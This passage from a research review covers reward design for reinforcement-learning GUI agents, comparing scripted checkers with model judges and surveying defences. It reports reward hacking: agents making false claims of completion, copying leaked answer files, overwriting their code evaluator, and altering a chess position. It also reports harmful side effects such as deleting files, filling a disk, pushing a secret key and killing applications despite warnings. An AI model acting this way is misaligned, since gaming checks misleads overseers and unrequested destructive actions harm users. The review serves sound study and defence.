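| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, operating system | 25.6% | 28.9% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
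| Qwen3-VL-8B, Chrome | 14.5% | 20.6% | 14.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Impress | 49.3% | 50.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, operating system | 26.7% | 24.2% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| Average | 26.5% | 29.8% | 24.8% | 24.1% |

Training with SeekJudge's reward beat training with the checkers' reward in five of the six settings, and by 3.3 points on average. CUAJudge did better than the checkers with UI-TARS but worse with Qwen, where it passed a growing number of attempts that the checkers rejected. OS-Themis beat the checkers in only one setting.

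This result is surprising because the tests used the same kind of checker that had supplied the less successful reward. An agent trained on the checkers' verdicts could learn their particular requirements, which should help it in the tests. Qwen agents trained with the checkers did do better on the training tasks, succeeding 56.2% of the time, compared with 48.9% for those trained with SeekJudge. The advantage did not carry over to new tasks, possibly because the agents learned habits that suited the checks for a few training tasks too closely.

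The experiment is small, though. The three domains together have 59 training tasks and 58 test tasks, so a gain of 3.3 points corresponds to about two test tasks. Wan and colleagues give a standard error of 1.15 points, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 5.5. They estimated the standard error from three pairs of repeated runs, so it covers variation between runs but not how the results might differ on another set of tasks.

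Averaging over five points in training also favours a reward that improves agents early. The agents trained with the checkers' rewards were still improving steadily, so a longer run might narrow the gap. Because the checkers scored every test, the results don't measure how often people would have considered the tasks done.

### A judge that had learned from the checkers

SeekJudge depended partly on the checkers. Its statistical model was based on about 1,000 checker-labelled attempts by the untrained agents in these same three domains. CUAJudge and OS-Themis had no such preparation, which could explain part of SeekJudge's advantage over them.

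Wan and colleagues tested this once, with UI-TARS on Impress. They replaced the statistical model with the version they had fitted for judging recorded attempts, which used none of the agents' attempts from these experiments. Test success fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still 6.1 points above the checkers' 30.4%. This suggests that the gain doesn't depend on the special fit, but Impress was the domain where UI-TARS gained most. The replacement also still relied partly on scripted labels, because one of the three benchmarks used to fit it takes its labels from execution-based rules.

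### Do graded scores explain the gain?

SeekJudge also gives a more detailed reward than the other judges. Its reward for an attempt is

R = S + (2/N) × (sum of the N step scores)

where *S* is the score for the whole attempt and *N* is the number of steps. A step that completes part of the task scores +0.15, a harmful action scores −0.15, and a detour scores −0.05. Dividing by *N* prevents an agent from earning more simply by taking more steps.

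With a reward like this, eight failed attempts rarely get the same score, so GRPO can favour an attempt that completed most of the task over one that did nothing. A yes-or-no reward would score all eight the same and produce no update. This might explain why SeekJudge beat the checkers, so Wan and colleagues also trained UI-TARS on Impress with simpler versions of the reward.

| Reward | Success on training tasks | Success on test tasks |
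|---|---|---|
| Checkers, yes or no | 43.0% | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded score | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, graded score and step scores | 30.1% | 38.8% |

SeekJudge beat the checkers by 5.5 points with only yes-or-no scores, so graded scores can't fully explain its lead. Adding the graded score alone lowered the result slightly, and adding step scores raised it by 5.2 points. The standard deviation between runs was about two points, so the order of the three SeekJudge versions is uncertain.

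Giving each step its own reward did not help consistently. In a separate test across all six settings, it lowered success in four and raised it in two, with effects ranging from −10.0 to +10.3 points. Both extremes occurred in the operating system domain, which has only 12 test tasks, so each task accounts for more than eight points.

The comparison between judges also complicates the case for precision. On recorded attempts in OmniGUIRewardBench, whose labels come from scripts, OS-Themis had 88.4% precision and 63.1% recall, while SeekJudge had 85.3% precision and 85.0% recall. Agents trained with SeekJudge, the less strict judge, performed better, which fits the view that a judge can reject too many successes. But SeekJudge also gave graded scores and used a calibrated statistical model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recall.

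### Other comparisons

The version of *VeriCUA* with a trained Judge also served as a reward for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent on 206 OSWorld tasks, each involving one application. The test included those tasks and 74 others, each requiring several applications. A task counted as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded.

| Reward during training | All 280 tasks | The 74 multi-application tasks |
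|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.9% (123 tasks) | 17.6% (13) |
| *ZeroGUI*'s judge | 45.4% (127) | 20.3% (15) |
| VeriCUA with a prompted Judge | 45.7% (128) | 20.3% (15) |
| VeriCUA with a trained Judge | 47.1% (132) | 23.0% (17) |

Training on the trained Judge's reward raised the agent's score by 3.2 points (nine tasks) over the starting model. That agent beat the one trained on the prompted Judge's reward by only four tasks, which is weak evidence that a more accurate verifier trains a better agent. During training, the trained Judge agreed with the checkers on 81.4% of attempts and the prompted Judge on 77.8%. The prompted Judge also rejected successes about twice as often (10.0% against 4.6%). Both agents improved even though their Judges' accuracy was in or near the range that damaged models in the study Gupta and Joshi cite, so that range isn't a general threshold. No agent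 in this experiment trained on the checkers' verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether VeriCUA's reward is better or worse than the checkers'.

Cao and colleagues' experiment with imitation apps compared a model judge with a programmatic checker, and the two rewards trained almost equally good agents. Studies that introduce a new judge more often omit this comparison. Wan and colleagues note that the papers on OS-Themis and OpenWebRL, a system for training visual web agents, compare their rewards only with other model judges or with the untrained agent. They describe Sumyk and Kosovan's 2026 work on reinforcement learning with autonomous evaluation as another that uses a general judge without labels for individual steps. PRO-CUA, another web system, outperformed training on a scripted reward, but that script checked whether the agent's actions matched a reference recording, and a GPT-5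 judge scored the final results.

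## How agents come to exploit judges and checkers

Reward hacking means learning behaviour that raises the measured reward without doing the task better. Reward hacking depends on a false positive that the agent can repeat. If a judge misreads a blurred number and passes a failed attempt, the agent gets a reward but learns nothing it can reuse. But if the judge passes any attempt that ends with a confident claim of success, the agent can make that claim on every task.

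### Which errors spread

Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the agent can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues studied which triggers do the most damage, using a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = the average of A* over the attempts that show behaviour t

A* is the advantage an attempt would get from a verifier that is always right. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. Each success then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the agent ends by claiming success in both successes and two of the failures, the conditional advantage of that claim is (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 4 = +0.58. If it stops before the last step only in failures, the conditional advantage of stopping early is −0.58.

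Accuracy collapsed when the verifier rewarded a behaviour that was common from the start and had a negative conditional advantage. When the rewarded behaviour had a positive conditional advantage, accuracy tended to level off too early, even if the behaviour was rare at first. Behaviours that were rare at first and had a negative conditional advantage usually faded before they did any harm.

By this reasoning, a judge that rewards claims of success would probably stall a GUI agent's progress, because real successes also end with such claims. A judge that passes attempts that stop early could do more damage if such attempts are common. Both predictions are extrapolations from arithmetic.

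The leaky programming tests that Zhang studied were a harmless case, because wrong passes did not become more common during training. About 9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, and an audit confirmed that roughly half of those were wrong.

### How a measured error rate goes out of date

When a judge wrongly passes an attempt because of some behaviour, that behaviour appears in more of the agent's next attempts. The judge passes those too, so the behaviour spreads further. But the developer's estimate of the judge's accuracy comes from attempts recorded when the behaviour was rare.

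In this hypothetical example, the judge passes every real success and every failure that shows the behaviour, and rejects all other failures.

| Per 100 attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 10 | 15 |
| Failures with the behaviour | 5 | 60 |
| Other failures | 85 | 25 |
| Attempts the judge passes | 15 | 75 |
| False positive rate | 6% | 71% |
| Precision | 67% | 20% |

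The judge is the same throughout, and on the old recordings it would still have a false positive rate of 6%.

A verifier's error rates can shift even when no model trains against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that checked language models' answers, and its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models got stronger. They also describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and the trained models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. A short run can therefore end before the agent finds a weakness.

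### Two verdicts on every attempt

Wan and colleagues measured this drift directly while training Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld tasks, scoring every attempt with both the training reward and OSWorld's checkers. The table shows how the pass rates, averaged over Chrome, Impress and operating system tasks, changed over 75 training steps.

| Reward used in training | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the checkers' pass rate | Its pass rate minus the checkers', start | Same difference, end |
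|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge passed fewer attempts than the checkers at first, but far more by the end of training. Comparing the two pass rates before training would not have shown that this would happen.

The gap does not measure hacking exactly, because checkers also reject valid work. If all the additional passes were real successes, the checkers recognised 69% of them for SeekJudge (9.5/13.7), 63% for OS-Themis and 17% for CUAJudge. The first two figures are plausible, since the scripts in *AgentRewardBench* recognised only 55.9% of successes. The CUAJudge figure would require checkers far worse than any audit has found.

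Part of CUAJudge's rise may have another innocent explanation. At the start, it rejected at least 7 in every 100 attempts that the checkers passed, and it may have missed fewer such successes later, as the agent's work became easier to recognise. Average pass rates can't distinguish this from new false positives, but a human review of late attempts that CUAJudge passed and the checkers failed would. Wan and colleagues' blind review of disagreements covered a different judge and different attempts.

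Exploitation is still the most likely reason for much of CUAJudge's gap, while SeekJudge's could come entirely from the checkers' errors. A small gap does not guarantee a good reward, since Qwen agents trained with OS-Themis did about as poorly on new tasks as those trained with CUAJudge.

### What agents do to win approval

These pass rates show how far the verdicts diverged but not what the agents did. Few published accounts describe GUI agents learning to fool a judge. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found audits of how agents' work is verified, but no studies of how verification errors affect training.

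The known weaknesses of judges suggest two ways agents might learn to exploit them, though neither is a documented result of GUI training. Sun and colleagues say judges accept unfinished tasks because their verdicts follow the agent's text more than the screen. Such judges would reward false claims of completion. A judge that receives only the last screenshot could reward an agent for ending on a convincing screen, whatever happened before.

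The documented cases come from neighbouring fields:

- In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model trained against a judge began 94% of its answers with the same stock phrase, which the judge tended to accept. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge passed.
- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on questions about images can learn to describe visual evidence that the image does not contain.
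- *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), on agents that use software tools, warns that an agent can rerun the same test several times to make a judge believe that it is repeatedly fixing and retesting its work.
- Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system that automatically rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score. It added the judge's favourite vocabulary to every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more precisely than before.

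A close parallel comes from robotics, where a vision-language model also judged success from images. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only the model's verdicts as the reward. The model often marked the task complete too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs.

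### Exploiting a scripted check

Although an agent can't pass a script's tests by making a false claim, it can learn to satisfy only the conditions the script tests and ignore the rest. Shi and colleagues describe several ways this happens in office work.

Some checks reward resemblance to an expected answer. In one task, the agent had to clean disorganised data and present it as a spreadsheet, a written report and slides. Most of the points came from matching reference files, and the same figures earned credit in all three documents, so an agent could score highly by reproducing the reference values without cleaning any data. In another task, an agent found the file of expected answers and copied its text into two financial risk reports, and both reports passed.

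Other checks search for words or numbers without testing how they are arranged. An agent can earn full marks with an unstructured list of values when the user wanted a table with labelled rows. If the check measures overlap with the wording of the task, the agent also earns credit by copying the instruction into the document.

Blank templates and unedited files can score over 80%, which is a particular problem for GRPO. Suppose four of eight attempts leave a template untouched and score 0.8, while the other four do some of the work but disturb the formatting and score 0.6. GRPO gives the untouched templates an advantage of +1 and the attempts that did some of the work −1, so the agent learns to do nothing.

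An agent can also change the evidence itself. Shi and colleagues cite an agent that had to beat a chess program and altered the board position until the program resigned. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, a small language model could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It came to do so in 99.9% of attempts, and its rate of correct solutions fell to 1.2%. Such hacking developed most easily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce. A GUI agent faces similar conditions when its tasks are hard and it can edit the files or settings that the checker reads.

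Shi and colleagues distinguish weak checks from cheating agents. A high score on a weak check doesn't prove that the agent cheated, because an honest agent can also benefit from a lenient condition. Proof has to come from the trajectory, such as a step where the agent opens the answer file. The developer should repair the check either way. Shi and colleagues repair checks by recalculating the results from the submitted work, counting each figure once and using the reference only as a secondary test.

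### Defences before training

Removing the opportunity to cheat has some of the clearest results. In Wahi's system, agents found stored answer files and passed all 47 cases in a contract-review test. Without the files or any tools to search for them, the same system passed 68.1%. Gupta and Joshi report that tightening the scripts that grade tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering task success. A GUI agent needs file access to do its work, so a developer can't lock down the machine completely. The developer can still keep the answers and evaluation scripts elsewhere.

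Wahi discovered the leak because one of the 47 cases had a faulty expected answer that no honest review could produce, and the agents still passed it. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. In reinforcement learning, the developer would have to leave these cases out of the reward, or the agent would earn points for cheating. The cases also detect only the use of leaked answers, not attempts to mislead a judge.

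Before training starts, developers can also search for wrong answers that earn high rewards, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends. The paper tested realistic faults, such as a verifier that accepts the first number in a response, and found that the resulting false positives follow patterns that an optimiser can exploit. For office tasks, developers can test the reward with blank files and corrupted answers.

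For judges, attempts that stop partway are a useful test. Gumbsch and colleagues take a few recorded demonstrations of a task and cut each one off at every possible point, which produces many examples of unfinished work. Another model then rewrites the judge's instruction to maximise

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority. It can also lead the search to an instruction that rejects everything, so the method repeats the search from several starting points and keeps the best instruction. Robots trained with the improved instructions did better in simulation, and the method also worked on a real robot. The most common error of GUI judges is passing unfinished tasks, so shortened recordings could test them in the same way.

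A judge or checker with a low error rate in these tests can still lead to poor training results. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the truth with one that accepted wrong answers on only one side. The second made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, because it pushed the model consistently in one direction. A developer therefore needs to examine which behaviour each error would reward as well as how often it occurs.

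The recordings used to prepare an agent for reinforcement learning need checking too. Gupta and Joshi describe six language models first trained on examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Selecting the examples by a trusted measure of success, instead of the hacked reward, removed the problem. *CUA-Gym* and many other GUI systems also start by training on recorded attempts, so a judge's false positives could enter the training data at that stage.

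### Defences during training

There is less evidence about which defences work once training has begun. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used a single task or a few models.

A second verdict that isn't used in the reward, like the checkers' scores in Wan and colleagues' experiment, can reveal a growing gap between reward and actual success, but it needs to make different mistakes from the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes. They also cite a study in which a model trained against one judge learned to fool the stronger judge that measured its progress. Checkers or people are therefore safer choices than another judge, and scoring only a sample of attempts would reduce the work.

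Audits of high-reward attempts can show what caused the gap. In one test on artificial examples of cheating by coding agents, showing a detector ten attempts together raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.63. The detector still missed most cheating that depended on the meaning of the work. In another study, an auditing agent that knew nothing about the judge identified all six training runs in which the model had exploited that judge. Shi and colleagues recommend combining automated audits with human review.

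Once an audit has found a repeated exploit, the developer can penalise it. *Lean4AgenticRL* uses scripts that give a step −1 if they detect a pattern such as repeated or empty commands, and 0 otherwise. Because the scripts never add reward, the agent can't gain any by satisfying them.

Another option is to retrain the judge on the agent's own attempts. *WebRL* trained its reward model on attempts by its own agents and some of its comparison agents, labeled by scripted rewards. This makes the judge's training examples resemble the attempts it has to score, but the paper did not test whether it prevents exploitation. *EvoRS* (2026), a method for open-ended tasks outside GUI work, goes further by using the model's latest responses to review the reward system at regular intervals and changing it when needed.

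The strongest evidence for retraining comes from a language-model study in Gupta and Joshi's review. Training judges to reject known triggers prevented all eight collapses that their false positives had caused. But a new search found other triggers, which the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining is unlikely to be enough.

Egashira and colleagues tested training runs that occasionally used a correct verifier. Using it every tenth step was enough to keep runs from levelling off early, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger and also learned to solve the problem. The faulty verifier then passed every attempt, which gave GRPO nothing to learn from, so almost all further progress came from the steps with correct rewards.

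## Ways of combining checks and judges in one reward

Checkers and judges tend to make opposite errors, as *AgentRewardBench* found for web agents. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to mark. The best rule-based checker passed none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the right ones. A learned reward model passed up to 91.7% of the right answers, but at that setting it also passed 46.4% of the wrong ones.

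A checker and a judge may make up for each other's errors, depending on how the reward combines them. In the formulas below, C is the checker's score and J is the judge's, both between 0 and 1.

### A different source for each task

The simplest design never uses both scores on the same attempt:

R = C if the task has a checker, and J if it does not

*MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) divides tasks between scripts and a judge to reward a phone agent. Scripts with full access to the emulator score tasks with a clear-cut result, and the judge scores tasks that would take too much work to script. A separate penalty discourages the agent from repeating the same actions. Together, the scripts and judge agreed with human annotations 83% of the time, but this figure doesn't show which of them made most of the errors. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* also divides scoring by task. Scripts score games, a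 language model compares answers to browsing questions with a reference answer, and the agent's own model judges general GUI tasks.

One way to combine them is to score some tasks with a script and the rest with a judge. GRPO compares each attempt only with others at the same task, so a lenient judge doesn't make attempts at its tasks look better than attempts at scripted ones. But each task has only one source of reward, so the other source can't correct its errors. The judge also scores the tasks whose success is hardest to define.

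### Both must accept, or either may accept

When the checker and the judge each give a yes-or-no verdict on every attempt (C and J, each 1 or 0), the reward can require both to accept, R = C × J, or at least one, R = max(C, J). Suppose the checker accepts 5% of failures and rejects 30% of successes, while the judge accepts 15% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. If their errors are independent, the rule requiring both accepts 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% of failures and 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% of successes. The table applies the rules to 1,000 attempts, of which 100 succeeded.

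| Rule | Successes passed | Failures passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 61% |
| Judge only | 90 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 40% |
| Both must accept | 63 of 100 | about 7 of 900 | 90% |
| Either may accept | 97 of 100 | about 173 of 900 | 36% |

Requiring both the checker and the judge to pass an attempt suits hard tasks, where false positives do the most damage. It also takes less compute, because the judge runs only on the 115 attempts that the checker passed. If a pass from either one is enough, the judge has to run on the 885 that the checker rejected.

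The 90% precision assumes that the checker and the judge make independent errors, which is unlikely. If an agent saves a blank PDF under the right name, a script that tests only for the file will pass it, and so may a judge that sees the file listed in the folder. Suppose the judge passes 60% of the failures that the checker passes, instead of 15%. Requiring both to pass then lets through 27 failures, and precision is 70%. If the judge passes every failure that the checker passes, precision falls to 58%, slightly worse than the checker alone, because the judge still rejects some real successes. Overlapping errors also weaken the "either" rule, which in the worst case misses 10 successes instead of 3.

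Training can increase the overlap between the checker's errors and the judge's. If a failed attempt earns a reward only when both wrongly accept it, the agent learns to repeat failures of that kind.

A reward that requires both the checker and the judge to accept can never pass more failures than the checker alone, however much their errors overlap. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which covers the software that runs AI agents, gives a theorem on how to add a model judge without raising the rate of false acceptances. But it warns about correlated errors, even between scripts, because people or models write the scripts.

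The published examples of the "either" rule come from outside GUI work. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model rechecks mathematics answers that a rule has rejected, which raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, uses a language model when a rule can't decide, such as when the agent gives another valid name for the same thing. Short answers with a reference solution are much easier to judge than a long GUI attempt, so the same rule would probably admit many more false positives on desktop tasks.

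### Gates and weighted sums

A check and a judge often assess different parts of the work. A script can test a total in a spreadsheet, while a judge reads the accompanying note. A weighted sum adds the results:

R = wC + (1 − w)J

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) scores its long workflows this way, with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of any task's score. They answer yes-or-no checklists, and the benchmark uses a judge's prompt only if it reliably separates correct results from similar-looking incorrect ones. An agent can earn many points without finishing the work. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available points but completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

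The hard gates that Shi and colleagues recommend for checkers can also overrule a judge. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains tool-using agents for education, uses the formula

R = 0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J, or 0 after a critical violation

T measures whether the agent's tools had the intended effects, P measures whether the agent followed the right order, and J is a judge's score for the content. After a critical violation, such as corrupting protected data, the system doesn't call the judge. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, ties most of its checks to particular criteria. Failing such a check fails the criterion, but passing it is not enough to pass the criterion. Failing a mandatory criterion sets the whole reward to zero.

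Suppose an agent has to enter a month's travel costs in an expense form, attach the receipts, put the entries in date order and write an explanation. Scripts score the first three parts and a judge scores the explanation. Each part is worth a quarter of the points, and the gate requires the correct expense total.

| Attempt | Total | Receipts | Date order | Explanation | Weighted average | With gate |
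|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | right (1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| C | wrong (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The average ranks A first, although its claim is for the wrong amount. If these three attempts form a GRPO group, A gets an advantage of +0.98 and B gets +0.39, so training reinforces the wrong claim more strongly than the right one. With the gate, B gets +1.41 and the other two get −0.71.

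The gate also has drawbacks. It gives A and C the same score, and if every attempt gets the total wrong, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. It also makes a faulty check more harmful, because a script that rejects a correct total over a currency sign would take away all the points instead of a quarter of them. Gates therefore work best on a few essential facts that a script can test reliably.

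### Keeping the judge inside limits set by the checker

Tao and colleagues keep accepted attempts above rejected ones, as the gate does, but use a reward model to rank the attempts within each set. Within a group, attempts that the checker rejects get rewards between −α and +α, and attempts that it accepts get rewards between 1 − β and 1 + β. The reward model's scores determine each attempt's place in its range. With α and β at 0.1, the best rejected attempt gets a reward of 0.1 and the worst accepted one gets 0.9.

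A small model trained with the combined reward scored 66.3 on hard-to-mark mathematics problems. The same starting model scored 57.1 when trained with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Simply blending the two scores tended to destabilise training.

The limits preserve the ordering only when the checker's verdicts differ. If the checker rejects all eight attempts, only the reward model ranks them. Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the effect of a small α. If the reward model gives one failure a higher score and the other seven the same lower score, that failure gets the same advantage as a lone success in a group of eight would.

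### Turning a rubric into scripts

Scale AI's method uses either a deterministic check or a judge for each rubric item. Shi and colleagues start with a rubric written by professionals and turn every item that a check can score accurately, such as a count or a file format, into a script. The judge scores the items that need interpretation, and a human expert verifies that the judge receives the right input. Before using a new script, the researchers run it on defective work to confirm that the score falls.

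Scale sells training data, and the 38 office tasks in its analysis come from its own dataset, so the company has a commercial interest in these results. It reports that the scripts and the judge agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge passed. This means that the scripts rarely reject what the judge accepts. The measure can't show whether they catch the errors that the judge catches, because a script that passed everything would score 100%.

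The case for converting items is stronger where exact repeatability matters, since Scale's judge gave different scores to identical copies of one output.

Another test showed how much a judge depends on its input. The judge gave a perfect reference answer for a financial memo only 0.5, because the software that prepared the memo for judging had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. After Shi and colleagues added a vision model to read the charts, the score rose to 0.98. The added step also revealed a real error in another model's memo, where a bar showed a loss as a gain, and that memo's score fell to 0.35.

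The judge had marked the missing charts' items as correct, even though its output included a statement that it couldn't verify them. The post doesn't specify on which items the reference answer lost half its points. But the example shows that a judge can give credit for something it hasn't seen, so giving a judge the items that a script can't score doesn't ensure that they are scored correctly.

Scale's post reports no training runs, so it can't show whether agents learn more from the converted rubrics.

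### Partial credit on top of a checker's outcome

A model can also add partial credit to a checker's yes-or-no result. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal GUI reward as the final outcome plus a weighted score for each step. They warn that too many intermediate rewards encourage reward hacking.

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, take the step scores from milestones. Their method, ADMIRE, has a language model read a successful attempt and list its key events, such as clicking the search button. The model revises the list when the agent finds a better route. A small text model then compares the description of each action with the next milestone, and a close enough match counts as reaching it. The reward at step *t* is

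Rₜ = outcome + format + λMₜ

The outcome is 1 or 0, and the format term is −1 for an invalid action. Mₜ is the milestone score, and its weight λ shrinks as training continues. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone get a milestone score. In a failed attempt, every step gets the share of milestones the attempt reached, plus a bonus if that step reached one. Each step of a failed attempt that reached three of four milestones therefore gets at least 0.75λ from the milestone term, compared with zero if the attempt reached none.

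Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *StainFlow*, use a vision-language model to follow objects that matter to the task, such as a contact's name or a file. Each object gets a score equal to the model's confidence when it is visible, and the score decays after it disappears. High or changing scores mark candidate steps. The model then looks at related screenshots from anywhere in the attempt to decide whether each candidate made new progress. The step reward gives 40% of its weight to the object scores and 60% to confirmed progress. The advantage is

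Aₜ = (normalised outcome) + η × (normalised step reward)

In a group with two successes and six failures, each failed attempt starts with an advantage of −0.58. With η at 0.5, a step scored two standard deviations above the average gains 1.0, which raises its advantage to +0.42. Training then reinforces that step even though the attempt failed. This is useful if the step made progress and harmful if the model misjudged it.

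Both papers compare the same agent trained with and without the extra credit. The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, with ranges covering two sizes of the model that scores the steps.

| Reward | Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.8% | 48.3% |
| Outcome only | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| Step scores only | 36.2% | not tested |
| Outcome and ADMIRE | 44.0% | 56.9–57.8% |
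| Outcome and OS-Themis | not tested | 58.6–60.3% |
| Outcome and StainFlow | not tested | 60.3–62.3% |

These are the most direct GUI ablations of a combined reward, and every combination beat the outcome reward alone. The gains are small in absolute terms. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, ADMIRE led by five tasks in its own paper and by three or four in Hao and colleagues' test, while StainFlow led by seven to nine. StainFlow's training tasks also came from the same templates as the test tasks, with different details.

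ADMIRE's result on MobileMiniWob++ suggests that the benefit can carry over to tasks the model was not trained on. Training the 7B model on outcomes alone lowered its score there from 57.6% to 51.1%, while ADMIRE raised it to 61.1%.

In the ablations, removing the progress score from failed attempts hurt ADMIRE the most. Adding it to successful attempts lowered performance, since the outcome reward already covers those. Hao and colleagues varied η, the weight on the model's step scores, from 0.1 to 1.5 and found that 0.5 worked best.

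Neither method corrects the final verdict. If the checker rejects a valid attempt, partial credit only softens the penalty.

In *UI-Mate*, a teacher model identifies the steps that mattered, but it can only multiply each step's advantage by a weight of zero or more. It can therefore remove the penalty for a good step in a failed attempt but can't turn that penalty into a reward. If no attempt in a group succeeded, the system doesn't use the teacher's scores.

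### A judge that only vets the checks

Developers can also use a judge before training starts. *CUA-Gym* uses one to look for faulty checks among its generated tasks, then trains the agent using rewards from the checking scripts alone. Since the agent gets no rewards from the judge, it can't learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the developer pays for the judge's verdicts only once.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times. The script gives every attempt a score from 0 to 1. A judge gives it a 0 or 1 based on the final screenshot, the instruction and a checklist drawn from the instruction. The pipeline averages each source's scores over the attempts and applies these rules:

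| Average scores | What happens to the task |
|---|---|
| Both between 0 and 1, and closer together than a threshold δ | Accepted |
| Both 0 | Removed as probably unsolvable |
| Both 1 on the first attempt | Kept less often, as probably trivial |
| At least δ apart | Returned to the agent that wrote the check |

That agent receives a description of the disagreement and revises the check, and Sonnet attempts the task again. If the two scores still disagree after two revisions, the pipeline drops the task. *CUA-Gym* reports 1,278 removals at this stage, but that count covers only unsolvable and trivial tasks, so the number of faulty checks that the judge exposed is unknown.

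The rule can also miss disagreements because it compares averages, not verdicts on individual attempts. If the script passes only the first two of four attempts and the judge passes only the last two, both average 0.5 and the task is accepted, although they disagreed on every attempt. Partial credit can also make the rule reject a task when both are correct. If the script correctly gives 0.6 to several half-finished attempts and the judge correctly fails them all, their averages differ by 0.6.

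Double scoring also misses any fault that Sonnet's attempts don't trigger. For example, if Sonnet always pads the employee numbers to five digits, the script and the judge will agree, and nobody will notice that the check also accepts eight digits. *CUA-Gym*'s scaling experiments vary the number of tasks and environments rather than the vetting, so they don't show how much the second score improved the trained agents.

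## Damage that a reward for the end result does not see

Combining a checker with a judge prevents damage only if at least one of them checks for it. Suppose an agent has to export a report as a PDF into Documents, but the export fails because the disk is nearly full. The agent deletes a folder of holiday photos, then exports the report successfully. A checker that tests only for the PDF gives full reward, and so does a judge that is given only a screenshot of the PDF in its folder.

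The deletion is a side effect, an unrequested change to the machine or an account. The same reward would miss a changed privacy setting or a warranty the agent added to an order.

### Why training lets the damage through

Deleting the photos is a shortcut here. The careful way is to find the export option that shrinks the images, which takes longer. If the deletion didn't affect the export, successful attempts with and without it would get the same reward, and GRPO would reinforce both equally.

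Suppose four of eight attempts delete the photos and all four succeed. The other four look for the export option, but only one finds it before the step limit. Each success gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failure −1.29. The four that look for the export option therefore average −0.77, so training moves the agent towards deleting files.

Strong agents already take risks of this kind. *OSWorld 2.0* describes one that noticed it had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task anyway, and filled the disk. Another pushed a project to GitLab with a secret key in one of its files. After an unexpected prompt appeared, a third repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored the warnings about recovering documents.

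The benchmark has eight scripted checks for severe side effects. They cover leaked passwords and keys, damaged documents, a filled disk, leftover processes and several kinds of weakened security settings. The benchmark reports these results separately from the task score, so an agent can fail one of the checks and still get full marks for the task.

### How often successful attempts overstep

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this kind of damage for agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets through tool calls instead of a screen. Each of its 201 tasks lists the changes the user has authorised. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change.

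About three-quarters of those runs come from deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding an email when two messages fit the description. The agent should ask which one the user means, so the benchmark counts any change as a violation and automatically treats the goal as met. On the other 156 tasks, the agent overstepped in 4.1% of successful runs (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%). In a typical case, the agent answers a customer's email and also comments on a linked internal ticket.

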